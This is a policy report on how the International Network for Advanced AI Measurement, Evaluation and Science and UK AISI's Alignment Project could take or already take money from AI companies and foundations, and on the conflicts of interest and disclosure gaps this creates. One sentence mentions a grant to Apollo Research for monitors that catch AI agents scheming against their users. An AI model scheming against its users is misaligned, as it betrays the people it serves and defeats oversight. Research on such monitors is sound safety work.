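# Outside Funding for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes: Sponsorship, Disclosure and Conflicts of Interest

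## The network and the proposal to let outsiders pay for its projects

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) is a group of ten government bodies that work on methods for testing advanced AI systems. Its members represent Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Until December 2025 it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, named after the institutes that several governments had set up since 2023 to examine the most capable AI models for risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Each member does its own work at home, and through the Network they compare methods, run some tests together and write guidance for other testers.

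Governments pay for this work. In 2024, three researchers suggested that companies, foundations and civil society groups could also pay for particular projects. The difficulty is that some of the most likely funders build the models that the institutes test. Whether the idea is workable depends on the rules about who receives the money, what the funder may decide, and what the institutes tell the public about the funding.

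### History and membership

The Network originated in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which leaders of ten countries and the EU endorsed in Seoul on 21 May 2024 and the UK government published. The leaders declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners" and listed steps that such cooperation "may include", such as jointly creating tests, but they did not found an organisation or promise money. The Network's membership differs slightly from the list of signatories. Germany and Italy signed in their own right but now take part only through the EU, and Kenya, which had not signed, joined before the first meeting.

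That meeting took place in San Francisco in November 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) describes the Network as "a forum that brings together technical expertise from around the world". Its four areas of work are research, testing, guidance, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. The statement is worded as intentions throughout ("we plan", "where appropriate") and does not mention finance. The United States became the first chair. Governance and structure were still on the agenda, according to the American fact sheet on the launch, *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International...*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the US institute.

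The same fact sheet describes the Network's first joint test, which gives some idea of what its "projects" involve. Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B on general academic knowledge, its tendency to make things up when it should stick to a given text, and its performance in several languages. They learned that small differences in method between testers can change the results. The test was meant as a pilot for larger ones.

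Elizabeth Kelly, the American director who held the chair, resigned after the change of administration in Washington, and the chair stayed empty until July 2025. The members then met in Vancouver and elected Oliver Ilott, director of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), as the news site THE AI reported in *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK's AISI, Elected as Next Chair of International AISI*. At the same meeting they argued about the Network's name. The American and British institutes had both dropped "safety" from their own names and wanted the Network to do the same, but Japan, Singapore and South Korea objected. The head of the South Korean institute confirmed to Yoo (2025), in *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*, that opposition from some members had stopped the change. Five months later, in December 2025, the members adopted the present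 name after a meeting in San Diego, and the UK became "Network Coordinator", according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

The members do not all want the same thing from the group. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the American side said its aim was technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". An outside funder would deal with ten mandates and probably ten views of a given project's purpose.

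In July 2026 the Network met in Seoul again, with people from industry and civil society present, and completed its first guidance document. UK AISI reported on the meeting in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance, the Network's *Best Practice* (2026), is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not build, often on behalf of governments or businesses. It covers automated evaluations, in which software puts existing questions to a model and grades the answers, often using a second language model. It leaves out tests of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with tools), attempts to break a model's safeguards, assessments by human experts, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful. Much of that work is likely to cost more, since it takes human participants, specialists or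 long computing runs. The members have said they will turn to agents next.

### Who pays now

Each member covers its own costs. As of 2024, the Network "has not required dedicated funding to function", according to *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024). The UK and US institutes did the secretariat work of organising meetings and passing on information, with help from other parts of their governments, such as the US State Department. The UK institute, the best-resourced member, supported projects in all areas of the Network's work.

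Little seems to have changed since. The mission statement, the December 2025 announcement and UK AISI's report on the 2026 Seoul meeting do not mention a common budget, a secretariat or legal personality, and there is no public sign that the members have created any of them. The closest thing to a secretariat is the coordinator's role, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes as leading the work on best practice documents in 2026.

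The lack of legal personality is the least visible of these gaps and probably the most important for sponsorship. An organisation with legal personality can own money, sign contracts and answer for both in its own name. Adan and her co-authors thought the Network was "better conceptualized as a gathering of various different entities rather than itself an entity", and a gathering cannot do these things. A company that wanted to pay for a Network project would need a legal entity to receive the contribution, sign for it and account for it. This receiving body could be a member institute, its ministry or an outside organisation acting for all the members. The funder would then come under that body's rules on gifts and conflicts of interest, since the Network has published none of its own.

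The members' budgets differ widely, though the available figures are old and inconsistent. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, put most annual budgets at around $10 million and the UK's at about £50 million. The more established institutes had some 20 to 30 staff each. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) put the UK's funding at £100 million for the whole period to 2030, which is inconsistent with £50 million a year. They listed $10 million for the United States, €46.5 million in setup money for the EU's AI Office and C$50 million for Canada, but could not establish a figure for Japan or France. Kenya and Australia had not said whether they would found an institute, though Australia has since done so.

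### The 2024 proposal

Adan, Guest and Araujo wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, just before the San Francisco meeting. They began with what a shared fund could pay for: a small secretariat, so that joint work no longer depended on the goodwill of one or two institutes; more ambitious working groups; and the costs of members that cannot afford to take part.

They then went through possible sources of money, starting with governments. If the Network became a proper institution, governments might owe contributions under a formula, as they do in some international organisations that charge members according to national income. In the shorter term, governments could give what they liked. The three authors then turned to outside funders, writing that the Network "could also consider" money from companies, philanthropies and civil society organisations, "especially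 for sponsoring specific projects", but would have to set up "more robust transparency mechanisms".

The proposal to let outsiders pay is only that one sentence. The commentary does not specify what the mechanisms would be, who would run them, or whether transparency alone would be enough. This is understandable in a short piece that covers many other subjects, but anyone who wants to act on the idea has to supply the rules.

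In the same paper, Adan and colleagues were wary of AI companies' participation in the Network, and the limits they suggested could inform those rules. Companies could be observers, with no part in decisions, and could join working groups where their expertise is most needed and there is less danger of capture, meaning that a public body comes to serve the industry it is supposed to examine. A group that sets the Network's priorities should not necessarily include them. Members might invite companies to only some meetings, or hear them only through formal consultations, and could require them first to comply with the voluntary safety commitments they had made at the White House and in Seoul. Adan and colleagues also advised against giving the whole Network access to models before release, because the information is sensitive and some members have weaker cybersecurity than others.

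The paper does not connect this advice with its sentence on funding, and the two are in tension. The paper is most open to admitting companies to short-lived groups with a single project, and it would also let companies sponsor single projects. The same firm could then sit in a working group and fund it. An observer seat that is harmless when a company contributes only expertise may be less so when the company also pays for the work.

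### The basic concepts, on one example

Suppose a company wants to show customers that its language model gives little help to people trying to break into computer systems. It offers a member institute $500,000 to test this in six languages. This hypothetical offer can illustrate most of the terms used in debates about outside funding.

The offer is project sponsorship because the $500,000 can be spent only on one named project. If the company had let the institute spend the money as it saw fit, the offer would have been general support. Sponsorship is easier to account for because the project has a budget and an end date. It also gives the funder some power over what gets studied, even if the funder takes no part in the study, because the funder chooses which project to offer money for.

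The company might instead make an in-kind contribution, such as computing credits, early access to the model, or one of its engineers on loan for six months. Such contributions are already ordinary in this field. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026) describes a NIST consortium on AI measurement that is open to organisations able to contribute expertise, products, data or models. In-kind gifts may look smaller than a cheque but make the institute more dependent on the donor. An institute that loses $500,000 can look for the money elsewhere, but normally only the developer can grant early access to its model.

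A third way to give is through a pooled fund, which mixes contributions from several funders so that no one can trace any funder's money to a particular grant. This weakens the link between a company and the test of its model, but how much depends on who else contributes. If all the contributors are AI developers, they may well share an interest in tests that make the industry look safe.

The company in the example has a direct interest, meaning a commercial stake in the outcome of the project it pays for, because a good result helps it sell the model. A foundation that paid for the same test but owned no shares in AI companies would have no such stake, though it might have strong opinions.

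Two kinds of conflict of interest can arise at the institute. If the scientist who leads the test owns shares in the company, or hopes to work there next year, she has an individual conflict of interest, which is a private interest that could affect her official judgement. The usual remedy is recusal, meaning that she withdraws and a colleague takes over. Even if nobody at the institute has a private interest, the institute has an institutional conflict of interest if the $500,000 makes up a fifth of its yearly spending on tests and the company has hinted that it may pay again. Recusal does not help in that case, because every colleague who could step in depends on the same money.

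The institute can set up a firewall, a set of rules that keep the funder out of choosing, conducting and publishing the work. The institute would pick the questions and the graders itself, and would publish whatever it found. The company might see the draft to point out factual errors, but would have no right to delay or soften it. A firewall protects the one test fairly well, but does much less to stop the hope of further funding from influencing the institute.

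Safeguards such as recusal and the firewall limit the effect of an interest, whereas disclosure only tells others that the interest exists. For example, the CSIS paper on the Network ends with a line thanking Microsoft for its support. The paper also mentions Microsoft as a member of the American institute's consortium and as a signatory of a letter asking Congress to give that institute a legal basis. The closing line lets readers take the connection into account, but it does not by itself show what, if anything, kept Microsoft from influencing the text.

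The Network's members already agree that evaluators should report their methods, choices and justifications so that others can repeat the work, according to UK AISI's summary of the consensus after the San Diego meeting. Funding sources are not on the list, though UK AISI did not present it as exhaustive. The Canadian institute's contribution, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, calls for enough information for readers to understand, trust and responsibly use the results. Including the funder's name would be a small extension of that principle.

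### The case for outside money and the case against it

Inequality between members is perhaps the best argument for letting outsiders pay. A joint test in many languages is more useful if institutes that know those languages take part, and some of them have little to spend. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) listed nine of the ten members, all but Kenya, as represented at the 2025 meeting in Vancouver, though Kenya's absence may have had nothing to do with money. A sponsor who paid for a poorer member's staff and travel on one project would still be covering costs that no common budget covers now.

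Outside funding could also help with computing costs. The Network warns in its guidance that evaluations use computing resources and human time, and that third-party evaluators "will often be resource constrained". It leaves open whether a version of a test that uses less computing counts as good practice. The French institute published a post on what evaluators should do first when resources are short. A cloud company could help directly by giving computing credits, which can cost it much less than the list price to provide.

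Adan and her co-authors also hoped that joint funding would bring continuity. The need for it became clear in 2025, when an election in one country left the Network without a chair for months. But sponsoring single projects would do little to provide continuity, because the money ends with the project and does not pay for the people who keep the group together between projects. Paying them would require general support, which creates more dependence when it comes from companies. So outside money is easiest to defend for individual tests, and it is better for governments to fund the secretariat.

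But the proposal adds to an existing worry about impartiality. Before any question of payment arose, Araujo and colleagues noted that critics already thought the institutes' close relations with industry might affect their judgement. CSIS's case for the institutes relied on their freedom from the financial self-interest that makes people doubt companies' own safety work. An institute that takes a developer's money loses part of that advantage. The loss would be greatest in the most sensitive tests. Institutes have good reasons to withhold details of tests on chemical, biological and cyber risks, but this prevents outsiders from rerunning them. Outsiders have to trust the institute's results, and their main reason to do so is its independence.

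Outside funders' influence over the Network is a related problem. CSIS recommended that the members who invest most in the Network should have the greatest say in its direction. This is a defensible way to reward effort among governments, but applying it to outside funders would give them the influence that a firewall is meant to prevent. If the members adopted the principle for themselves, a company that pays for several projects could reasonably point out that it already applied to everyone else.

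Finally, funders can withdraw their support, and an institute may have little control over whether they do. Rozen's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* relays a Telegraph report that in the autumn of 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI their new models before release, and then reversed itself. The US government had interrupted an in-kind contribution that neither the companies nor the institute had publicly asked to end. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister who announced the reversal, was confident that the tests would go ahead. But NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* quotes him as adding that anyone who relies on another's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". A smaller member that had built its testing programme around one company's credits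 would be in a much weaker position than UK AISI, which is the best-funded institute of its kind.

Some outside money has come in despite these objections. Foundations joined governments in pledging funds for research on synthetic content when the Network launched, and AI companies now pay into the Alignment Project, a research fund that UK AISI runs.

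## The 2024 pledges for research on synthetic content

At the San Francisco meeting in November 2024, six funders pledged money for research on synthetic content, meaning text, images, audio and video that AI has generated or heavily altered. The research was meant to find ways to limit harms from such content, such as fraud, impersonation and nonconsensual sexual images. Three of the six funders were not governments, and their pledges were the first outside money for a Network agenda.

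A month earlier, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Frontier Research on Mitigating Risks from Synthetic Content* (2024) had called on public and private funders to support work on the subject and invited suggestions on where money and people could do the most good. The institute did not offer to receive any contributions itself. Each funder could pay researchers directly, so it did not matter that the Network had no legal entity that could take the money.

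### The sums

The table lists the promises in NIST's fact sheet on the launch, in millions of US dollars, and adds them up in two ways.

| Funder | Promise | One year of each annual sum | All four Korean years |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Agency for International Development (USAID) | 3.8 in the current fiscal year | 3.80 | 3.80 |
| CSIRO, Australia's national science agency | 1.42 a year, no end date | 1.42 | 1.42 |
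| South Korea | 1.8 a year for four years | 1.80 | 7.20 |
| Knight Foundation | 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| AI Safety Fund | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Omidyar Network | 0.25 in 2025 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **Total** | | **11.27** | **16.67** |
| **Share from non-government funders** | | **38%** | **25%** |

The American government announced "more than $11 million" without explaining the sum. The one-year count fits this figure, so officials probably used it. But the fact sheet also gives Korea's four-year total of $7.2 million, which could confuse readers. SIIA (2024), a software industry trade association, repeated both numbers together. Subtracting Korea's total from the $11 million would leave about $4 million for the other five funders, although USAID alone had promised $3.8 million.

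Outside funders pledged $4.25 million, which is more than a third of the one-year total but only a quarter of the total for the longer period. Most of it came from the Knight Foundation, an American philanthropy best known for supporting journalism. AI companies' money could have come in only through the AI Safety Fund, which pledged $1 million, or 9% of the one-year total.

### What the announcement left open

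The USAID entry is the hardest to interpret. The $3.8 million was for training, research and the use of responsible AI in the countries where the agency worked, "including" research on synthetic content. The share for synthetic content could have been nearly all of the money or very little of it. If it was zero, the one-year total would fall to $7.47 million and the outsiders' share would rise to 57%. It is also unclear whether the $3.8 million was new money or part of the $14.6 million that USAID had announced in July 2024 for a new digital policy (Miolene, 2024, *USAID unveils a new digital policy to drive the next decade*). ExecutiveGov's *USAID Introduces New Digital Policy* lists responsible AI among the purposes of the $14.6 million.

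CSIRO's entry raises a similar doubt. The agency "is investing" its sum every year, which could describe a programme it would have run anyway.

The fact sheet contains almost nothing on who would receive the money or choose the projects. Korea's pledge was to go through its own institute's programme. Knight's was for "scholarship aligned with the research agenda", with no scholars or selection committee named. There were six funders with six budgets, and the fact sheet describes no joint procedure for spending them. Some of the press nonetheless wrote as if there were a single grant programme. Jackson (2024) wrote in *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* that the money "was allocated" and that certain kinds of scientists would be considered for grants.

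The American government presented the pledges as a response to a research agenda that was still unfinished. The public text, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Research agenda on risks from synthetic content* (2025), came out eight months later, in July 2025. Australia and Canada led the drafting. The agenda covers safeguards inside AI models, tests of watermarks and other techniques that show where content came from, the effects of synthetic content on public trust, and newer methods of detection. It does not bind the members, and it sets out no budget or procedure for choosing projects. Of the ten members, only the United States does not support it. The American government had asked for the money, and its aid agency had promised the most for the first year.

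The funders committed themselves to very little by promising to support the agenda, because most research on deepfakes or watermarks would fit somewhere in it.

### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund is the only funder on the list that spends AI developers' money. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI created the pooled fund in October 2023 with four philanthropic donors: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Jaan Tallinn and Eric Schmidt (later listed as his organisation, Schmidt Sciences). The Frontier Model Forum put the fund's size at over $10 million in *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* and at $12 million in its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). Neither document breaks the total down by donor, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the $1 million promised in San Francisco was company money.

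The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that the same four companies had founded earlier in 2023. The companies initially chose the Meridian Institute, a non-profit organisation, to run the fund instead of the Forum. A committee of independent experts, company experts and people experienced in grantmaking advised the institute, so developers had a voice in the fund.

Meridian gave the first grants, $4 million in all, to 12 recipients it had approached itself. The Frontier Model Forum promised in *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* that the recipients' names and results would be public. It also limited the grants to research on models that companies had already deployed, which excluded testing of unreleased models, where a developer has most to lose from a bad result.

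In December 2024, less than four weeks after the San Francisco meeting, the AI Safety Fund held an open competition for grants. Under the rules in *AI Agent Verification and Evaluation* (2024), projects could last up to a year and cost up to $500,000, and evaluators would judge them on eight criteria, including likely impact and plans for peer review and open access. The fund also stated that it "is independent of its funders" and that applicants who had criticised those funders could still win grants.

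Applicants also had to be eligible under the fund's conflict of interest policy. The call does not describe what the policy forbids, and there seems to be no public copy. The call mentions the policy only as a condition for applicants, so it is unclear whether it also covers the people who judge proposals or the company staff who advise on them.

Meridian, the outside administrator, then announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, fees from member companies fund the Forum, and a board of their representatives oversees it. Its annual report lists six board members, from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, several of whom work on policy or public affairs. All four companies that pay into the fund now have representatives on the board of the organisation that awards its grants.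 A notice about the handover, which survives in an unofficial copy of the AI Safety Fund website, presented the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" as an advantage. That connection may help the Forum choose useful topics, but it is hard to reconcile with the promise of independence that applicants had read six months before.

In November 2025 the Forum awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients. They were chosen from over 100 applicants after "a rigorous review process", according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, which does not name the reviewers. Applications had closed in January, while Meridian ran the fund, so either Meridian or the Forum could have made the selection. The grants do not look like favours to the industry. Apollo Research, for example, got money to build monitors that catch AI agents scheming against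 their users, which is an awkward subject for any developer. Still, this shows only that the people in charge behaved well in one round. The fund no longer has an independent administrator, which is useful mainly when a project threatens a funder.

The Frontier Model Forum seems to have made no further change to the fund's governance in 2026. In August 2026 its *AI Safety Fund* page still listed two rounds of grants, with the remaining money reserved for narrow projects on urgent problems. Based on the $12 million figure, at most about $2.8 million remained, before deducting administrative costs.

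### From pledge to payment

A pledge is a public promise that usually nobody can enforce until the funder signs a grant agreement with a named recipient. Outsiders can check the names and sums in grant agreements and payment records if somebody publishes them. A pledge doesn't need a recipient, which makes it easy to announce at a summit.

USAID's pledge probably fared worst. The Trump administration dismantled the agency in 2025, ending 83% of its projects and moving the rest to the State Department, according to Wikipedia's *United States Agency for International Development*. The cuts included work on AI. Bloomberg Law's *AI Early Warning for Disease, Famine at Risk in USAID Tear-Down* reports that a programme with the Mozilla Foundation on responsible computing in Kenya, South Africa and other countries was cancelled, putting $1.8 million at risk.

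There seems to be no public record of what happened to the $3.8 million. USAID may have signed awards for some of it before the change of government. Devex's *Billions of dollars in US aid trickle in from State* (2025) found that American obligations for economic aid, meaning legal commitments to pay, had fallen by 65% in a year, and that many of the remaining ones dated from the last months of the Biden administration. But even signed awards could be terminated, and in September 2025 USAID (2025) was assigning officials to close out those that had been. NIST's copy of the fact sheet, last updated in February 2025, after the change of government, still lists the pledge in full. The wording of its Australian entry differs slightly from the U.S. Department of Commerce's version, so somebody had edited the list without changing USAID's pledge.

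The AI Safety Fund's $1 million is difficult to trace for another reason. The December 2024 competition was about AI agents, but one of its five topics was close to the Network's agenda: the authentication of synthetic media, including how well watermarks survive attempts to remove them. The Frontier Model Forum lists synthetic content among the subjects of the resulting grants, but none of the 11 project titles mentions it. They concern biological threats, cybersecurity, the oversight of agents and similar matters. A project may still cover synthetic media without mentioning it in the title. The fund could also argue that it kept its word, because the pledge referred to safeguards against "risks to security and public safety from model outputs". Almost every project would fit that description, including a study of protein-based biothreats.

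The Knight Foundation does not seem to have announced its $3 million separately. In December 2024, IPIE (2024), an international panel of researchers on the information environment, reported a $750,000 Knight grant for work in the neighbouring fields of digital literacy and information integrity. Neither the panel's notice nor the fact sheet links the grant to the pledge. Knight may count the grant as "aligned" research, or the pledge may refer to other work.

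Korea cannot yet have paid its full pledge, because it promised four annual sums less than two years ago. Omidyar pledged its money for 2025, so it should have paid by the end of that year. Checking whether Korea, CSIRO and Omidyar have paid requires searching each funder's own accounts. The agenda the Network published in 2025 does not mention the pledges.

Canada made no pledge in San Francisco, but CIFAR (2025), a Canadian research organisation, announced $700,000 for a two-year project to protect courts from synthetic content. The money comes from the Canadian institute's research programme, which CIFAR leads. The public therefore knows the project's funder, subject, amount and duration, which is more than it knows about any of the six pledges.

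### Whether separate accounts avoid conflicts of interest

Keeping the money out of the Network prevented an institutional conflict of interest at the member institutes, because none of them came to depend on Knight, Omidyar or the AI developers.

The conflict can still arise between the funder and the researcher. The agenda covers whether small adjustments to a model can remove its safeguards, and whether people can remove or forge watermarks. Developers have a direct interest in the answers, since poor results may reflect badly on their own products. The agenda also notes that well-resourced companies do much of the work on safeguards against non-consensual sexual images, and calls for more independent academic research. Grants from the AI Safety Fund could pay for that research, but the industry's own body would then choose which academics do it.

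Developers also had an earlier chance to influence the research, because the Network collected outside views on the draft agenda at the San Francisco meeting, which leading AI developers attended. There is no evidence that they skewed the agenda in their favour, and the published questions are fairly tough on them. But a company could in principle comment on the research questions and pay into a fund that picks the researchers, and a government fact sheet could then list that fund as a supporter of the Network.

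Nobody was responsible for checking this chain of funding for conflicts of interest. The institutes received no money, so their gift rules did not apply, and the Network had no such rules. The AI Safety Fund had a policy, but it was not public. Funding the research separately protected the institutes but made any conflict among the researchers harder to see. At most $1 million of company money was involved, so the damage could not have been large. The same arrangement would be much riskier for a joint test of the funders' own models.

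Most of this obscurity was avoidable. The American government could have limited the fact sheet to funders that agreed to publish the recipient and amount of each grant they made, and the name of whoever chose the project. The Network could then have kept a list of these grants on a web page, which requires neither a budget nor legal personality.

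## The Alignment Project: AI companies paying into a fund run by a member institute

The developers behind the AI Safety Fund now have their own industry body manage its grants. Some of them also support the Alignment Project, a fund run by UK AISI, a government institute. UK AISI launched it in July 2025 to pay outside researchers for work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under human control. The fund belongs to one member institute rather than the Network, and it does not pay for tests of particular models. It is still the closest thing to what Adan and her co-authors suggested, because companies contribute to a programme that a member institute directs.

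The fund started with over £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Its first backers were the Canadian institute, CIFAR, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, the Safe AI Fund and two British public research funders, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian institute and three smaller private funders joined in February 2026, and the total rose to over £27 million. Three Network members and four AI companies therefore support the same fund.

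### The first round of grants

The fund attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It asked 101 applicants for full proposals and chose 60 of them, so roughly one in 13 applications won a grant. Grants normally range from £50,000 to £1 million. The average is £450,000 (£27 million across 60 projects), though the total may include computing credits as well as cash.

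Most of the projects that UK AISI has described have little to do with product testing and would not judge a particular company's model. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying what rules and incentives would keep AI systems under control, and a group at Stanford is trying to make model training more predictable. LawZero, a non-profit, is building an AI system whose reasoning people can inspect.

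In February 2026 both the institute and the government promised a second round for that summer. By August the institute had stated on the fund's website, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, that applications were closed and that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. It also put the first-round awards at over £27 million. That would mean the whole sum is committed, and that the institute would have to ask its backers, including companies whose models it tests, for new contributions to run another round.

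### What is public about the backers

OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), according to its announcement, *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. That is about 21% of the fund's total and almost half of the £12 million it gained in February 2026. The table shows what the fund and its backers have announced about the other contributions.

| Backer | Published amount | Form | Published condition |
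|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $7.5m (about £5.6m) | Money | None |
| Amazon Web Services | Up to £5m | Computing credits | None |
| Anthropic | None | Computing resources | None |
| Microsoft | None | "Funding", without details | None |
| Canadian institute and CIFAR | Up to C$1m | Money and computing resources | Canadian research only |
| UK AISI, Australian institute, UKRI, ARIA | None for any one of them | Not stated | None |
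| Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy | None | Not stated | None |

The companies' share of the fund is impossible to work out from these figures. When OpenAI and Microsoft joined, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* gave OpenAI's sum but mentioned only "additional support from Microsoft and others". At the launch, Anthropic announced that it was contributing computing resources but did not put a value on them, in a post that the news site LatestLY reproduced. Whether the AWS credits count towards the total is also unclear. *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025) said that the fund would provide them "in addition" to its £15 million, which suggests that they do not. If they do count, and researchers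 use all of them, OpenAI and AWS together supply about 39% of the £27 million, before anything from Microsoft or Anthropic.

The Canadian contribution is much easier to trace than OpenAI's. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) named the four researchers who would receive it, described their projects and said each would get C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. Amii (2026), an AI research institute in Alberta, named CIFAR's programme as the source of the money for two of the researchers. Nobody seems to have published the same details for OpenAI's contribution. At the average grant size, it would pay for about a dozen of the 60 projects, but outsiders cannot tell which.

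The Alignment Project is not strictly a pooled fund, though OpenAI's money may have gone into a common pot, in which case no such list would exist. UK AISI told applicants in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that the grant agreement would be between their university and "the funder(s)", and it distinguished the projects it funds directly from the rest. Researchers apply once, and any of several funders may then pay them. The Canadian grants clearly work this way.

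OpenAI's contribution could follow either pattern. The company wrote that it would "co-fund" the project and that Renaissance Philanthropy, itself a backer, was supporting the grant's administration. This does not establish which organisation received the money. It may have gone to the British government, in which case the rules on gifts to departments apply, or Renaissance Philanthropy may have passed it straight to universities.

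The British government is stricter about outside money for researchers than for itself. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which includes UK AISI, has published its standard agreement for the grants it pays for. It requires researchers who want to accept other money for the same project to first tell DSIT the amount, purpose and source, and DSIT can refuse permission. For most of the fund's own backers, the public knows the source of the money but not the amount or purpose.

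### Who chooses the projects

UK AISI handled applications in two stages. It first checked applicants' eligibility and then gave their short proposals to its own researchers, whom it calls Research Sponsors. They judged each proposal on its relevance, feasibility, innovation and practical use, and on the team's ability. The published timetable allowed about a week for this, which looks optimistic for more than 800 proposals. The sponsors then spent several weeks helping shortlisted applicants write full proposals.

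For the second stage, the institute kept the sponsors off the assessment panel so they could not favour projects they had helped to write. This panel made recommendations, and a "Selection Board Panel" took the decisions. The call documents and the grant announcement do not name the members of either panel.

Funders can still take part in assessing applications, although separating helpers from judges is a sensible precaution against bias inside the institute. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria" before the final decisions. Applicants also had to give UK AISI and its partners any information they needed for background checks, and either could remove applications that failed.

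Under the rules of the first round, Anthropic and AWS could have read proposals, scored them and in some cases excluded them. There is no public record of whether they did. Both companies mainly offered computing resources, and they may not have wanted to read hundreds of proposals. But a developer could misuse these powers by giving low scores to projects that might embarrass it. Even if it scored every proposal fairly, it could learn unpublished ideas before its competitors did. The call documents do not appear to limit what backers may do with the proposals they read.

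OpenAI's position is clearer. The company announced its grant in February 2026, five months after applications closed. It wrote that its money did not create a new selection process "nor influence the existing process", and only increased the number of vetted projects that the fund could support. If this is right, reviewers had already assessed the proposals when OpenAI's money arrived, which is a real safeguard.

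This safeguard depends on timing, however, because in a later round OpenAI would be a backer from the start and, under the existing guidance, could score applications like any other funder. The public assurance also comes only from OpenAI. The government's press release does not mention any limit on the company's role.

### Who controls the results

Researchers own what they produce. Under the standard agreement, DSIT receives a free licence to use the results in support of other projects and to share them with others. Researchers may charge the cost of publishing their results to the grant, and they must acknowledge the department's support whenever they write or speak about the project.

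Those terms apply only to grants that DSIT pays for. UK AISI warned applicants in *How to apply* that other funders "may issue different terms and conditions", which do not seem to be public. When applicants asked whether they would need approval to publish, UK AISI answered that this would depend on the funder and the type of project, and advised them to check before releasing results. Ownership is of limited use to a researcher who needs a funder's permission to publish. The public documents do not show whether any company requires this.

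The standard agreement also gives DSIT considerable power while a project is running. The department reviews the work every month, pays only after researchers have spent the money, and can change the activities or the size of the grant by written notice. Either side can end the agreement with 30 working days' notice. These powers are normal for a ministry responsible for public money. An AI developer with the same powers could stop a project whose early results it disliked, so it matters whether the agreements for company-funded projects give the company these powers.

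The fund also offers businesses venture capital in exchange for shares, whereas universities and non-profit organisations receive grants. An investor has a direct interest in the results, because a disappointing study lowers the value of its shares. UK AISI told applicants that projects funded by venture capital might raise "additional considerations around commercial or sensitive information", which implies that their results may be less open.

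### The advisers

A board of seven outside experts advises the fund. UK AISI says the board guides the fund's "direction and research focus", while the government wrote in its February 2026 press release that the board leads the project. Neither description includes voting on individual grants. But an adviser could also sit on a selection panel without outsiders knowing, because the panels are anonymous.

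One of the advisers is Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted in July 2025 that he was also on OpenAI's board when the fund began. The fund's website and the two government press releases give only his university post. OpenAI was not yet a backer, so it did not gain this connection by paying for it. If he was still both an adviser and an OpenAI board member in February 2026, the fund had an adviser with duties to a company that supplied about a fifth of its money.

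The public record shows Kolter's two roles, one of which the fund's own biographies omit. It contains no evidence that he recommended a grant, read a proposal or discussed OpenAI's contribution with the institute. His seat on the board was public knowledge, and he may well have declared it to UK AISI. The realistic concern is mild. A person who helps set research priorities could prefer topics that are comfortable for OpenAI, perhaps without noticing. A fuller biography would have let readers judge this for themselves.

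Another adviser, Yoshua Bengio, is closer to having a textbook conflict of interest, because he founded LawZero, which won one of the 60 grants. UK AISI's announcement mentioned that he founded LawZero, but not that he advises the fund. Again, there is no evidence that he took part in the decision. Alignment is a small field, and a fund that turned away every organisation with links to an adviser would lose some of its best applicants. The usual solution is for the adviser to recuse himself and for the fund to say so publicly. UK AISI's announcement does not mention a recusal.

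The institute told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage onwards, but it did not explain what counts as a conflict, whether the rule covers advisers and backers, or when a person has to withdraw. The public documents reviewed for this report include no recusal policy or register of interests for the fund's advisers and panel members, though the department may have one that it has not published. The conflict clause in DSIT's standard agreement applies only to the researchers who receive grants. They must avoid activities that conflict with the agreement and have procedures for dealing with actual or perceived bias.

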